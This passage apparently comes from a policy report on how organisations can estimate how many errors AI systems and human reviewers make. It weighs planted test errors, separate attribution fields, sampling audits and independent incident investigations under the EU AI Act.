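The estimate is rough unless the department plants many errors. If reviewers find 50 out of 100 planted AI errors, the true share of AI errors they catch could plausibly be from 40% to 60%, so the AI may have made between 50 and 75 errors. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, as they were for some of the AI systems that search logs for faulty steps. Reviewers would then seem better than they are, and the department would underestimate how many errors they miss.

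The department should also ask reviewers who made each planted error. Since it already knows, it can measure how often they blame the wrong party. Few companies seem likely to do this for travel budgets, and nobody should plant errors in a current patient's records. A hospital could use past cases instead, as the nursing study did.

Planted errors would probably improve the finance department's log more than separate fields would, because in the worked example missed errors lowered the AI's apparent share by ten points and misattribution lowered it by five. But separate fields take almost no effort to add, so the department has little reason to wait for one before introducing the other.

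#### Outside investigation

Neither remedy helps much if the person filling in the form wants a particular answer. Under Article 73, a provider investigates its own product, and the result may affect its sales. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter arguing that the most demanding European duties for frontier AI rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The letter also urges the Commission to follow up on its earlier requests for information. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards, which is useful but still relies on the companies' own accounts.

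Aviation has a better arrangement, in which independent bodies investigate accidents to prevent new ones and leave blame and liability to the courts. Something similar has begun for AI on a small scale. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. But outside investigators depend on access to a company's logs, and unless the law requires that access, a company that expects an unwelcome finding has a reason to limit it.

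They also can't investigate every wrong figure in every department, but they could re-examine a random sample of a company's entries and estimate how many name the wrong party. In the worked example, a large enough sample would show that about 18% of the errors logged as human were the AI's, and that about 11% of those logged as AI were human. The company could then correct its totals without reopening every case. Sampling would also discourage convenient attributions, since nobody filling in the form would know which entries the investigators would check.

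Investigators have to publish their findings to correct public records as well. The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, so the editors of the public databases have only news reports to rely on.
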